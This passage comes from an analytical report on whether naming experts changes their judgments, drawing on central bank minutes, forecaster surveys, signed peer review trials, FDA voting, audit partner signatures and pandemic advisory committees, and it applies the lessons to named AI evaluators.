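It is harder to tell whether the paragraphs have made members more candid or more conformist. Members had voted under their own names for years, so the change didn't end their anonymity the way publishing the transcripts did at the Fed. They also know that markets will read their paragraphs the same day, and they can leave out doubts they voiced in the first day's debate. Researchers will need the transcripts to compare the paragraphs with the debate, but the Bank will not publish its record of the second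 day of the November 2025 meeting until about 2033, and it has never committed to publishing a record of the first day. The minutes do show that signed reasons are compatible with open disagreement on a committee whose members expect to dissent.

### What other central banks attribute

Sweden's Riksbank went further than the Bank of England, and much earlier. In 2007 it began to publish minutes that attribute comments in the discussion, as well as final positions, to named members. Readers could follow the economist Lars Svensson, for example, as he argued for lower rates over several years before he left the board in 2013. Outsiders can therefore judge Svensson against what later happened to inflation and unemployment, without waiting for transcripts.

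The Reserve Bank of Australia reveals much less. In July 2025 it published a vote count for the first time, 6 to 3 to leave rates unchanged, but did not name the three dissenters. The public learns that the decision was contested, and no member has to defend a minority position in the newspapers. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the same members dissent every time, or whether the dissenters have been right.

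The European Central Bank's main worry about publishing names is national pressure. Its Governing Council includes the heads of the euro countries' national central banks, who are supposed to set policy for the whole area and not for their own country. The Bank kept the minutes of its earlier meetings secret, with release due after 30 years. In 2015 it started to publish accounts of its discussions, which use phrases such as "some members" instead of names. Research by Iaryczower and colleagues on the Fed's regional presidents gives some support to this caution. After the Fed's debates became public, the presidents' recommendations followed local unemployment more closely. In simulations with larger regional differences, the committee made more mistakes when its debates were published, but not when they were secret. Voters and newspapers in euro countries probably press harder on their central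 bank governors than anyone in St. Louis or Kansas City does on a Reserve Bank president.

The Federal Reserve now publishes its policymakers' views both anonymously and by name. Since January 2012 it has published a chart that shows each FOMC participant's interest rate projection as an unlabelled dot. Readers can see at once how widely the projections are spread, including any extreme view that an average would hide. They can't match a dot to a vote or to the reasons behind it, except by guessing from speeches. Transcripts released five years later show who argued for what.

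## Forecasts, peer reviews and votes compared with and without names

Private economists in the United States also publish forecasts both with and without their names. At the end of each year, *Business Week* printed named economists' predictions for the next year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990, covers many of the same variables every quarter. The bank publishes a list of participants and their individual forecasts, but it identifies each forecaster in the data by a code number instead of a name. Economists call this survey anonymous, though strictly it is unattributed, because readers know who took part but not who predicted what.

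The Fed's transcripts show one committee before and after a rule change. Surveys let researchers compare similar experts who work under different rules at the same time. Better still, some journal editors have randomly chosen which reviewers must sign their reports, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

### Why named forecasters might exaggerate

*The Livingston Survey* (Croushore 1997) describes another Philadelphia Fed survey that doesn't reveal who made each forecast, and explains how attaching names could distort forecasts. Some forecasters might move toward the consensus, the average of everyone's forecasts, to avoid bad publicity if they turn out to be wrong. Others might make unusually bold forecasts to get noticed.

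Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used the *Business Week* forecasts to test whether forecasters manage their reputations. He reasoned that if they cared only about accuracy, their age should not affect how far they stray from the consensus. If they were managing their reputations, they should move toward or away from it as their careers progressed. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), his sample covered 118 economists and 15 computer models from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of additional experience, economists' growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, a large shift when growth forecasts are often only 2% or 3%. The more radical forecasts were usually less accurate, so forecasters became less accurate as they became established.

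Lamont thought the cause was a need for publicity rather than age itself. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. The change was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names during the period and so gained most from being quoted. He also thought that clients remember a forecaster's good predictions better than bad ones.

The business press encourages forecasters to stand out. Laster, Bennett and Geoum point out in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that magazines profile the previous year's most accurate forecaster, often with a photograph, and have little reason to embarrass the worst. In their model, firms pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which is split among those who are exactly right. Suppose 50 forecasters all agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being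 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. If only accuracy counted, all 50 would forecast the average, 2.1%. If only publicity counted, 25 would forecast 2%, 15 would forecast 3% and 10 would forecast 1%. Nobody would gain by switching, because each could expect 2% of the publicity (0.5/25, 0.3/15 and 0.2/10 are all 0.02). The spread of forecasts would look to readers like disagreement, even though all 50 hold the same view.

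Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that prints forecasters' names. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies, which probably value accuracy most, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from it.

Competition for attention therefore pushes forecasters away from what everyone already expects, whereas the wish to look well informed pulls experts toward it in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives in one model and estimated their relative strength from 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts. They estimated that an honest forecaster would have given private information a weight of about 0.13, but that the actual weight was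 about 0.27. If public information pointed to 3% growth and a forecaster's own evidence to 5%, the honest forecast would be about 3.3%, but the forecaster would publish about 3.5%. They concluded that competition mattered more than the wish to look well informed. They acknowledged that sincere overconfidence in their own evidence could have led forecasters to produce the same numbers, and that the estimate of exaggeration would also be too high if forecasters started from different assumptions.

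### The same question without names

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, looked for Lamont's pattern in the Philadelphia survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark attributed this to a methodological difference between the two surveys, and thought it pointed to a more general theory that could explain both findings. Croushore (2010), in *Philadelphia Fed Forecasting Surveys*, writes that Lamont's survey reveals who made each forecast and the Philadelphia survey does not. On this reading, established forecasters don't exaggerate in the Philadelphia survey because a bold forecast can't win them clients if nobody knows who made it. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, still give the danger of publicity-seeking as a reason for keeping names off the forecasts.

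The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of names. *Business Week* collected forecasts once a year, while the Philadelphia Fed collects them soon after each quarter's first growth figures, so forecasters have different information and look different distances ahead. Forecasters also weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys, so Lamont and Stark may have studied different kinds of people. Economists who agree to appear in a magazine may enjoy publicity more, for example.

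Other surveys make the explanation look even weaker. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied forecasts made from 1982 to 2002 by a panel of economists whose names and employers the *Wall Street Journal* prints beside their predictions. They found no tendency for economists to become more extreme with age, but they did find signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. They report that Pons-Novell (2003) also found differences between types of employer, but no effect of age, in the Livingston survey, where readers can't tell who made which forecast.

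| Survey | Can readers see who made each forecast? | Do forecasters grow more extreme with age? | Does extremeness depend on the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Business Week* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Blue Chip* | Yes | – | Yes |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | No | – |
| Livingston | No | No | Yes |

If names caused established forecasters to exaggerate, the effect should also have appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. Mitchell and Pearce may not have found it there because they studied interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate, not growth, and a radical growth forecast may attract more attention. Or *Business Week* may have had an unusual group of founders. The differences between employers are also a problem for the theory, because they persist in a survey that offers no individual publicity.

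### Forecasters who reuse their public numbers

One reason could be that economists don't bother to prepare a separate forecast for anonymous surveys. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) report in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* that Croushore and Lamont confirmed to them that forecasters often submit the numbers they have already prepared for public release. Changing the numbers would take work and bring no reward. Forecasters may also worry that the survey's editor would notice a difference and conclude that their public forecasts were insincere.

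If this habit is common, an anonymous forecast can still contain whatever distortion the forecaster adopted for the public, and Stark's result is harder to explain by anonymity. Forecasters who give the same number to both surveys can't be the source of the difference between them. Anonymity can explain only the part of the difference that comes from forecasters who change their numbers or appear in just one survey.

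The spread of the forecasts doesn't settle the question either, because a wide spread can come from honest disagreement or from exaggeration. In 2001 Ottaviani and Sørensen thought the wide spread in the Philadelphia survey might mean that its participants herded less. By 2012 they and Marinovic had calculated that the spread was wider than in the named survey, and suggested that the Philadelphia forecasters might be exaggerating more. Researchers would learn more by matching each person's forecasts in both kinds of survey, and Marinovic and colleagues thought the records might now make this possible.

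Gemmi and Valchev (2023) use another test for strategic forecasting in *Biased Surveys*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They present evidence that participants in the Philadelphia survey do send it their public forecasts, so its data can be used to study the incentives forecasters face in public. Their test relies on the difference between news that everyone sees and information that only one forecaster has. The main example of such news is the previous quarter's consensus, which participants can see before they forecast again.

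Suppose this consensus is higher than a forecaster expected. If the forecaster raises their forecast by the right amount, nobody can predict whether the new forecast will be too high or too low. A forecaster who wants to stay with the crowd raises it too much, so the actual figure tends to come in below the forecast, while one who wants to stand out raises it too little, so the figure tends to come in above.

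Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters reacted too little to the consensus and too much to their other information, which fits a wish to stand out. A psychological habit of overreacting to news would not explain this, because it should affect both kinds of information. Forecasters also underreacted to newly published economic data, though less than to the consensus, and this pattern also fits a wish to differ from their rivals.

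To check the result, Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for interest-rate decisions. The Fed releases these only after five years, and its staff don't need to attract clients. They found no sign of either bias. This supports the idea that competition distorts private forecasts, though Fed staff differ from private forecasters in other ways, such as resources and training.

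Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' true beliefs differ from one another by 20% to 80% less than their published forecasts do. Yet they also estimate that the average of the published forecasts is 30% to 100% more precise than the average of the true beliefs would be. Suppose that public information points to 2% growth, that growth will in fact be 3%, and that forecasters' private evidence is noisy but right on average. Because their individual errors largely cancel out, their average forecast will be about 2.25% if they honestly give that evidence a weight of a quarter, and about 2.5% if they exaggerate and give it a weight of half. The exaggeration makes each forecaster less accurate but the average more accurate, so it helps a reader who wants one number and misleads a reader who wants to know how much experts disagree.

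Lamont measured how conservative forecasts were by their distance from the consensus, and their content by their accuracy. He could not observe candour because he did not know what the forecasters really believed. Gemmi and Valchev inferred candour from patterns in forecast errors, so their conclusion depends on their account of how an honest forecaster would use information.

### Randomised trials of signed reviews

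Medical journals have produced stronger evidence about cause and effect, because their editors could choose at random which reviewers to identify to a paper's authors. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee, Evans and colleagues, 1999) describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) with 125 papers. The researchers sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly chose one who would have to be identified to the authors.

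Editors scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on a standard questionnaire. Anonymous reviews averaged 3.06 and signed reviews 3.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' recommendations and the time they took didn't differ significantly either. But 35% of the people asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The trial was too small to measure this effect precisely, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 24 percentage points.

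Walsh, Rooney, Appleby and colleagues (2000), in *Open peer review*, found larger effects at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Of the reviewers they asked, 245 (76%) agreed to sign their reviews. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by these volunteers. Signed reviews were better, more courteous and took longer to write, which looks like the discipline effect. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication.

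That leniency is harder to interpret. Signing may lead reviewers to read a paper more fairly, or it may make them wary of offending someone who could later review their own work. Walsh and colleagues measured the content of reviews through the quality scores, but they couldn't measure candour because they didn't know what the reviewers privately thought of the papers. In many journals reviewers can also send the editor confidential comments, so a reviewer may sign a polite report and be blunter with the editor.

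The BMJ later made it policy to identify reviewers to authors. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, compared two groups of reviewers who signed their reports for the authors. One group was also told that the journal might post the signed reports on its website. Reviewers in that group spent 25 minutes longer on their reports, but across the 471 manuscripts in the final analysis, editors' quality scores for the two groups differed by only 0.04 points out of 5.

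Every reviewer in this trial was already named to the authors, so it does not show what happens when a reviewer goes from unnamed to named, and it doesn't contradict Walsh and colleagues. The effect of a name may depend mostly on whether at least one interested reader can see it, and much less on how many others can.

### Refusal as a result

Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans approached 1,039 reviewers, and 568 (55%) declined to take part. Some must have been busy or reluctant to join an experiment, and there was no comparison group of people whose reviews the journal promised not to publish. The 1999 randomised comparison is therefore better evidence that naming causes refusals, although its estimate is imprecise.

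Refusals matter even when the completed reviews are just as good, because the editor loses the judgment of everyone who refuses. They can also change the balance of recommendations when no reviewer has changed their mind. Suppose a journal invites 100 reviewers, 40% of whom would recommend rejection. At the anonymous refusal rate from the 1999 trial, 77 accept, and about 31 of them recommend rejection. At the signed rate, only 65 accept. If the 12 additional refusals all come from the harsher reviewers, who have the most to fear from the authors, only 19 recommend rejection, and their share falls from 40% to 29%. A journal that compared only completed reviews might wrongly conclude that signing had made its reviewers more lenient.

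The actual trials do not show such a large shift. Van Rooyen and colleagues found no significant difference in recommendations in 1999, even though more reviewers refused when they were to be named. Walsh and colleagues chose who would sign only after reviewers had agreed to the possibility, so the extra leniency in their trial came from reviewers behaving differently when they signed. That design excluded the 24% who would not sign, so the results may not apply to them.

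Journal pilots suggest that reviewers object much more to publishing their names than to publishing their reports. Bravo, Grimaldo, López-Iñesta and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, studied 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017, covering a pilot in which Elsevier published the reports but let reviewers choose whether to be named. Publication didn't significantly reduce reviewers' willingness to serve, change their recommendations or slow them down, but 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be identified. The study compared the periods before and during the pilot without randomising, though it covered far more reviews than the randomised trials did. A journal that required names might have lost many of the other 91.9%, though some would presumably have signed rather than turn down the work.

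Anonymity doesn't guarantee participation either. In 1997 the Livingston survey had about 90 people on its mailing list, and 55 to 65 replied each time. They were unpaid, and their only personal credit was being named on a list of participants.

### Committees in the laboratory

Reviewers and forecasters mostly work alone, but many expert bodies discuss a question and then vote. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) reports a laboratory study of both stages. Each member of a small committee received private evidence whose reliability depended on the member's assigned ability. The members then discussed the evidence and voted, and they had an incentive to appear able to an observer. Fehrler and Hughes varied whether the observer saw only the committee's decision, the individual votes as well, or both the votes and the discussion.

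The researchers knew what evidence each participant had received, so they could measure candour directly by comparing that evidence with what the participant said, which is impossible with real reviewers. They also measured content by counting wrong decisions. Transparency made committees worse at combining their members' evidence, both in discussion and in voting, and error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. Participants were less candid in public, though they shared more of their evidence than the theory predicted.

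Suppose, for example, that one committee member's evidence is right 90% of the time and that two others each have evidence that is right 60% of the time. If all three admit how reliable their evidence is, the committee should follow the first member even when the other two disagree, and it will be right 90% of the time. If the other two hide their uncertainty from the observer and all three votes count equally, the committee will be right only 79% of the time.

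The experiment couldn't show the main benefit of transparency that Hansen and colleagues found at the Federal Reserve, because participants were given their evidence and couldn't prepare harder or bring more data when they expected an audience. Fehrler and Hughes measured how transparency affects a committee's use of the evidence it already has, but central bankers and journal reviewers must also decide how much work to do.

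### Voting in turn and voting together

Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show how the order of votes can matter even when every vote is public. These committees of outside experts advise on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency doesn't have to follow their advice. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the agency began switching to simultaneous voting, in which members commit to their votes before learning how their colleagues voted. The votes then go on the public record under members' names, and members explain their reasons. Urfalino and Costa (2015) call this "secret-public voting" in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*.

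Members who vote in turn may copy others even if they care nothing about reputation. In a committee of eleven, for example, each member's own reading of the evidence might be right 75% of the time, with approval and rejection equally likely to be correct beforehand. If the first two members vote for approval, a third whose own evidence points to rejection should still conclude that approval is three times as likely to be right as rejection. The third therefore votes for approval, and so does everyone afterwards, so the 11 to 0 vote reflects the evidence of only two people. Voting in turn, this committee will reach the wrong answer about 10% of the time, compared with about 3% if all eleven vote at once on their own evidence and the majority decides.

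Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, fitted a statistical model of this kind of behaviour to real FDA votes and concluded that members followed those who had voted before them. This is evidence of conformity, which is one source of conservatism. It is weaker evidence about candour, because researchers have no record of members' private beliefs and must infer them from the model. Members who vote together have usually just heard the same presentations and each other's questions, so their votes are less independent than in the example.

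Another weakness of comparing the years before and after 2007 is that Congress restricted the FDA's use of advisers with financial conflicts of interest that year, so the committees' membership may have changed along with their voting procedure.

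## Company audits signed by a named partner

An auditor reports on behalf of a firm, unlike members of an FDA advisory committee, who each give their own opinion. The audited company also pays that firm, which makes an audit a close parallel to an evaluation report on an AI company. For many years, most UK and US audit reports gave only the firm's name. Both countries now require firms to disclose which partner led the work, so researchers can test whether naming a person changes an institution's report.

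### How an audit firm reaches an opinion

A company's directors prepare its accounts, and the auditors judge whether those accounts give "a true and fair view". *Engagement objectives*, the audit firm RSM's description of its own work, presents this opinion as the auditor's primary responsibility.

Auditors rarely check every transaction. They identify where an error or fraud would be most likely or most serious, test a selection of items there, and ask managers to justify their estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. If managers refuse to correct an important error, the audit firm issues a qualified opinion, which states what the auditors could not accept. If the auditors doubt that the company will survive, they add a going-concern warning.

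The engagement partner leads the team and has primary responsibility for the audit. In the United States, a reviewer from outside the team also examines its main judgments before the firm issues the report. Readers can learn from the partner's name who is answerable for the opinion, but not whether a colleague disagreed. Publishing the name might make partners more careful without making their reports more candid.

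### A signature in the UK and a form in the US

The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires the responsible partner to sign the audit report in his or her own name, on behalf of the firm, for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008.

The US regulator of audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered a similar signature in 2009. After years of objections from the firms, it settled on naming the partner in a separate document, Form AP. For audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, the firm must file this form with the PCAOB within 35 days of the report first appearing in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Partners still sign only the firm's name on the report itself, though firms may choose to name them there.

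The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) gives the PCAOB's reasons for naming partners. Its inspectors had found that audit quality varied between partners in the same firm, so a firm's name was only a rough guide to quality. The PCAOB already used partners' histories to help choose which audits to inspect, and it wanted investors to have similar information. Each partner therefore has a ten-digit number in a public database, and when a partner changes firms, the old number is listed with the new one.

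### Better audits in the UK, or the end of a crisis

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. Their most common measure starts from accruals, the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash it received. Some of that gap is normal, because customers pay late. Accruals that a statistical model can't explain may mean that managers shaped the profit figure and the auditors let them.

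*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK audits just before and just after the signature rule. Unexplained accruals fell, auditors issued more qualified opinions, and fees rose. The paper also compared the UK companies with companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe. In one of these tests, with 2,104 observations, the fall in unexplained accruals was larger in the UK by 4.1% of a company's assets.

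*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts also had better information about UK companies after the change, and attributed part of the improvement to better audits.

The timing makes both results harder to interpret. For a company whose financial year ends in December, the last unsigned report covered 2008, the worst of the financial crisis, and the first signed report covered 2009. A comparison with foreign companies corrects for this only if the crisis affected them in the same way.

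Evidence from the Netherlands is less encouraging. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied several measures of audit quality before and after Dutch partners had to start signing, and detected no substantial change. They used the UK for comparison because it had not adopted the rule at the same time.

### First-year results in the United States

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, compared the first year of Form AP with the year before. Audit quality and fees rose, and firms finished their reports sooner. But the study had no comparison group of companies unaffected by the rule, so another change between the two years could have produced these results.

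Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, added such comparisons. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group the rule affected. If unexplained accruals fell by 0.5% of assets among companies with newly named partners and by 0.4% in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of only 0.1% of assets.

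Their main sample had between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. They compared it with three groups:

- Some large companies had already revealed their audit partner in published recordings or transcripts of shareholder meetings. Cunningham and colleagues found 167 of them in 2016.
- Others had received their audit reports in the seven months before the rule took effect.
- UK companies had been publishing partners' names for years.

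| Change after partners' names became public | Before and after only | Against companies with partners already named | Against companies that reported just before the rule | Against UK companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accruals | fell | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Estimated risk of misstated accounts | fell | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
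| Probable errors in opinions on internal controls | rose | no clear change | no clear change | not tested |
| Speed of recording bad news | not reported | rose | rose | not tested |
| Fees | rose | rose by about 4% | no clear change | no clear change |

Most of the apparent improvement disappeared once there was a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues used nine measures of quality, and eight showed no clear effect. On the ninth, companies recorded bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Accountants call this conservatism, in a different sense from staying close to an agreed view. We would expect this result if named partners feared blame for a hidden loss more than for a hidden gain, but it is a single result, and accountants dispute the measure's validity.

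A study that finds no clear effect may have been too small to detect one. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the range of effects that fitted their data. Compared with companies whose partners were already named, the change in unexplained accruals was between a fall of 0.019 and a rise of 0.014. Even the largest fall is less than half of Carcello and Li's estimate for the UK.

The study covers only the first year, so it could not use the clearest sign of a bad audit, a company later having to correct its accounts. On average, 786 days passed between the start of the period with the error and the announcement of the correction.

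### Why the countries differ

One explanation is that the UK required a signature, while the US required only a form naming the partner. Signing a report may make a partner feel more responsible for it, and the audit report is what investors read. Investor groups had asked for a signature for these reasons and regarded the form as second best. But Dutch partners also had to sign, and Blay and colleagues found no substantial change there, so a signature doesn't reliably improve audits.

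Existing legal pressure may matter more. American partners already faced inspections, personal penalties and lawsuits before their names became public, and audit firms argued that this made the partners accountable enough. Investors in the UK could not bring class actions, so a signature may have added more there. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that names matter most where the stakes are high. Unexplained accruals fell among companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, but the study's other measures of audit quality did not show the same pattern.

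Clients also already knew their partners. At large US companies, the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) often interviews several candidates before choosing one. Publication therefore let investors see the name too, but told the people who hire the auditor nothing new. Similarly, in the *British Medical Journal* trial, reviewers had already signed their reports for the authors, and the prospect of publication on the web made almost no difference to quality. Clients' prior knowledge could explain why names have small effects in general, but not the gap between the US and the UK, because British clients knew their partners too.

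### What outsiders learn from the names

Even if names don't change how partners work, they might help investors judge the audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that early research found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. Cunningham and colleagues say this was true even when a company had changed its partner. But they also cite an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. Investors may care about a partner's record when they are shown it, but not look it up themselves.

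George Mason University (2025) describes a study that sorted the audit partners of 2,829 listed companies from 2016 to 2020 by whether their first names were common. Accounts audited by partners with uncommon names showed up to 8.3% more deviation than those of similar companies whose partners had common names. The pattern also held when a company switched from one kind of partner to the other. This suggests that individual partners affect the audited accounts, although deviation is not necessarily error.

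An Australian study shows more clearly how naming partners can help expose a conflict of interest. Australia has required firms to identify the partner since the 1970s, and it also publishes audit fees and the members of audit committees. Researchers had to combine all three records to find partners who relied heavily on fees from a network of connected clients. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) reports that the probability of a going-concern warning was about 3.3% where this reliance was high and 7.3% where it was absent. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the fees made partners less willing to issue warnings.

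### Objections to naming, and the rules' answers

Legal liability was the audit firms' main concern in the United States. When a company sells new securities, US law requires the consent of any accountant named in its registration documents as having certified the accounts, and investors can sue that accountant if the documents are misleading. If the audit report had named the partner, these provisions might have applied to the partner personally. The PCAOB chose Form AP largely because it is not part of those documents. The PCAOB conceded that the form might still affect other kinds of lawsuit, but did not think it had to rule out every effect on liability. The UK addressed the same concern in the Act, which states that signing the report does not expose a partner to any additional civil liability.

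The UK and the US disagreed about whether companies could withhold names for safety reasons. The UK provision, headed *Circumstances in which names may be omitted*, lets a company leave the name out of published reports if it reasonably believes that publication would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation. The company must pass a resolution and notify the government. Under the text reproduced by Better Regulation, published copies must mention the resolution, so readers learn that a name has been withheld. The PCAOB refused to include a similar exception, pointing out that US companies had long published the names of their directors and financial executives with no sign of increased danger to them.

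Audit firms also argued that naming one partner misrepresents a team's work, and that a "star" system might discourage partners from taking on difficult clients. The PCAOB replied that the engagement partner's role is unique, and that investors could benefit from partners' reputations, as clients of other professions do.

Economic theory suggests subtler side effects of naming partners. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* argues that when only the firm's name is public, partners have a reason to check each other's work, because a failure damages them all. If one partner takes most of the blame, the others have less reason to check, and quality may rise or fall overall. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye model firms that worry publicity will help their best partners find better jobs. These firms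 may assign those partners to clients where their ability is less visible, even if audits suffer.

A signature is also worth little if the signatory never read the report. *Particulars of Fact and Acts of Misconduct*, from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes a senior manager at the audit firm BDO who repeatedly let reports go out between 2015 and 2019 without the knowledge or approval of the partners responsible. In some cases, the manager pasted in their electronic signatures.

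### Signing without standards or a track record

Auditing has detailed standards that let regulators judge a partner's work separately from what later happened to the client. The FRC's *Final Settlement Decision Notice* (2026), on the 2019 audit of the construction group NMCN, lists both BDO and the engagement partner as respondents. AI evaluation has no such agreed standards, and an evaluator's duties may come mainly from a contract with the developer. If something goes wrong, critics can easily blame the person who signed, but they will struggle to establish what a competent evaluator should have done. Lukyanov and colleagues' proposal to judge advisers by the evidence they had at the time is hard to apply until evaluators agree on what counts as enough evidence.

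AI evaluators also sign few verdicts. Suppose that half of all signatories are careful and get 5% of their verdicts wrong, while the other half are careless and get 10% wrong. An audit partner who has signed 50 verdicts with no known errors has a 94% chance of being careful. For an AI evaluator who has signed three with no known errors, the chance is only 54%. It would be even lower if nobody had yet had time to discover the errors.

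Readers of AI evaluations would therefore learn less about evaluators' skill from published names than investors learn about auditors' skill, at least for some years. They could spot conflicts of interest much sooner if institutions also published who paid the evaluators and where they had worked before. The UK's safety exception would need some adjustment, because it lets the company under audit decide whether the auditor's name is withheld. Otherwise, an AI developer would decide whether a threatened evaluator could stay anonymous.

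## Pandemic advisers whose names were kept secret: the WHO in 2009 and the UK in 2020

The UK's audit rules treat withholding a name as a rare exception, but two bodies that took advice on pandemics made it their normal practice. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, kept the membership of its committee on the 2009 flu pandemic secret for more than fifteen months. The UK government did the same with its main scientific advisory group for the first 103 days of the group's work on Covid-19, a period that included the decision to lock the country down. Both said that secrecy would protect the advisers from outside pressure. Both later published the names, so outsiders can check what the secrecy hid and whether it made the advice more candid.

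### The WHO's flu committee

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, the WHO's director-general consults an Emergency Committee of experts before declaring an international health emergency. The committee on H1N1 influenza, or "swine flu", first met on 25 April 2009, and Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared an emergency on its advice. On 11 June she declared a pandemic. *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* (Mara, 2010) reports that the committee's support was unanimous.

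The public knew the name of only one member, the chair, John Mackenzie. In April 2010 he told a review of the WHO's response that the other names were kept secret partly to prevent conflicts of interest. He said this meant the drug industry could have approached only him, and that it had not done so.

This argument covers only new attempts to influence advisers during the emergency, not ties that already existed. A company that has paid a flu expert doesn't need a published list to find her. Such ties mattered because critics suspected the WHO of exaggerating a mild virus to trigger production of vaccines that governments had ordered in advance. The bank JP Morgan estimated the industry's vaccine profits for 2009 at $7 billion to $10 billion.

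*WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) describes a BMJ investigation published in June 2010. The journal found that Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan had prepared the vaccine annex to the WHO's 2004 pandemic guidelines, and that the WHO's readers had seen no declaration of his financial links to companies including Roche and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). It called on the WHO to name the members of its H1N1 committee and disclose their interests. The WHO said it had always planned to do so when the pandemic ended, and it published the list on 10 August 2010.

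### What the list revealed

Reports of the committee's size differ because some count the adviser separately. Mara (2010), in *WHO Declares Flu Pandemic Over; Experts Behind Response Revealed*, counted 15 experts and one adviser, while Sukkar counted 16 experts and advisers together. The WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* page now lists 14 members and the adviser.

Six of these people declared an interest. Four members, including Monto, had ties to the drug industry, as did the adviser, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London. The sixth person was a medical consultant to the airlines' trade association.

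The advisers' ties to industry varied considerably. Monto had consulted for five companies, for less than $10,000 each, and his research unit had received a grant from a vaccine maker. Ferguson had earned less than $7,000 from consulting in 2007, the year he stopped. The other three worked for public health bodies in the US and the UK, and industry had funded their laboratories, not them personally. The WHO could have disclosed these interests in 2009 without naming anyone.

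The WHO said that none of the interests was serious enough to exclude anyone, and that the members had known about each other's interests. Its spokesman called the system "honour-based" and said that flu experts are few and everyone wants the best ones. Ferguson told Sukkar that the committee never advised on drugs or vaccines, only on how the disease behaved and what stage the pandemic had reached. That answers the charge that members promoted particular products, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who thought that the declared stage set off the vaccine orders.

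Publication also led to a correction. The first list named Roche and GSK as Ferguson's past clients. He then sent the WHO more information, and the current version adds Novartis.

Tony Delamothe, the BMJ's deputy editor and a co-author of its 2010 trial of signed reviews, welcomed the list but saw no good reason why the public had to wait for it until the pandemic was over. In May 2011 the official review panel, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but concluded that keeping the names secret had fed suspicion that the organisation had something to hide. The panel thought secrecy might suit a committee that meets for a few days, but not one that serves for many months.

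The WHO now names the members of its emergency committees while they are still at work, as it did for Covid-19 in 2020, but it does not attribute views to individual members. After the Covid-19 committee's first meeting, in January 2020, the WHO announced that members disagreed about whether to declare an emergency, but did not say who had taken which side.

### The UK withholds its advisers' names

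The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the UK government's emergency committee, known as COBR, during a crisis. It has no permanent members, and the government's chief scientific adviser invites whoever seems useful. Patrick Vallance held that post in 2020 and chaired SAGE with the help of Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. SAGE had met 18 times by the evening of 23 March, when the government ordered the first lockdown. Ferguson attended, as did Maria Zambon, a virologist who had also sat on the WHO's flu committee.

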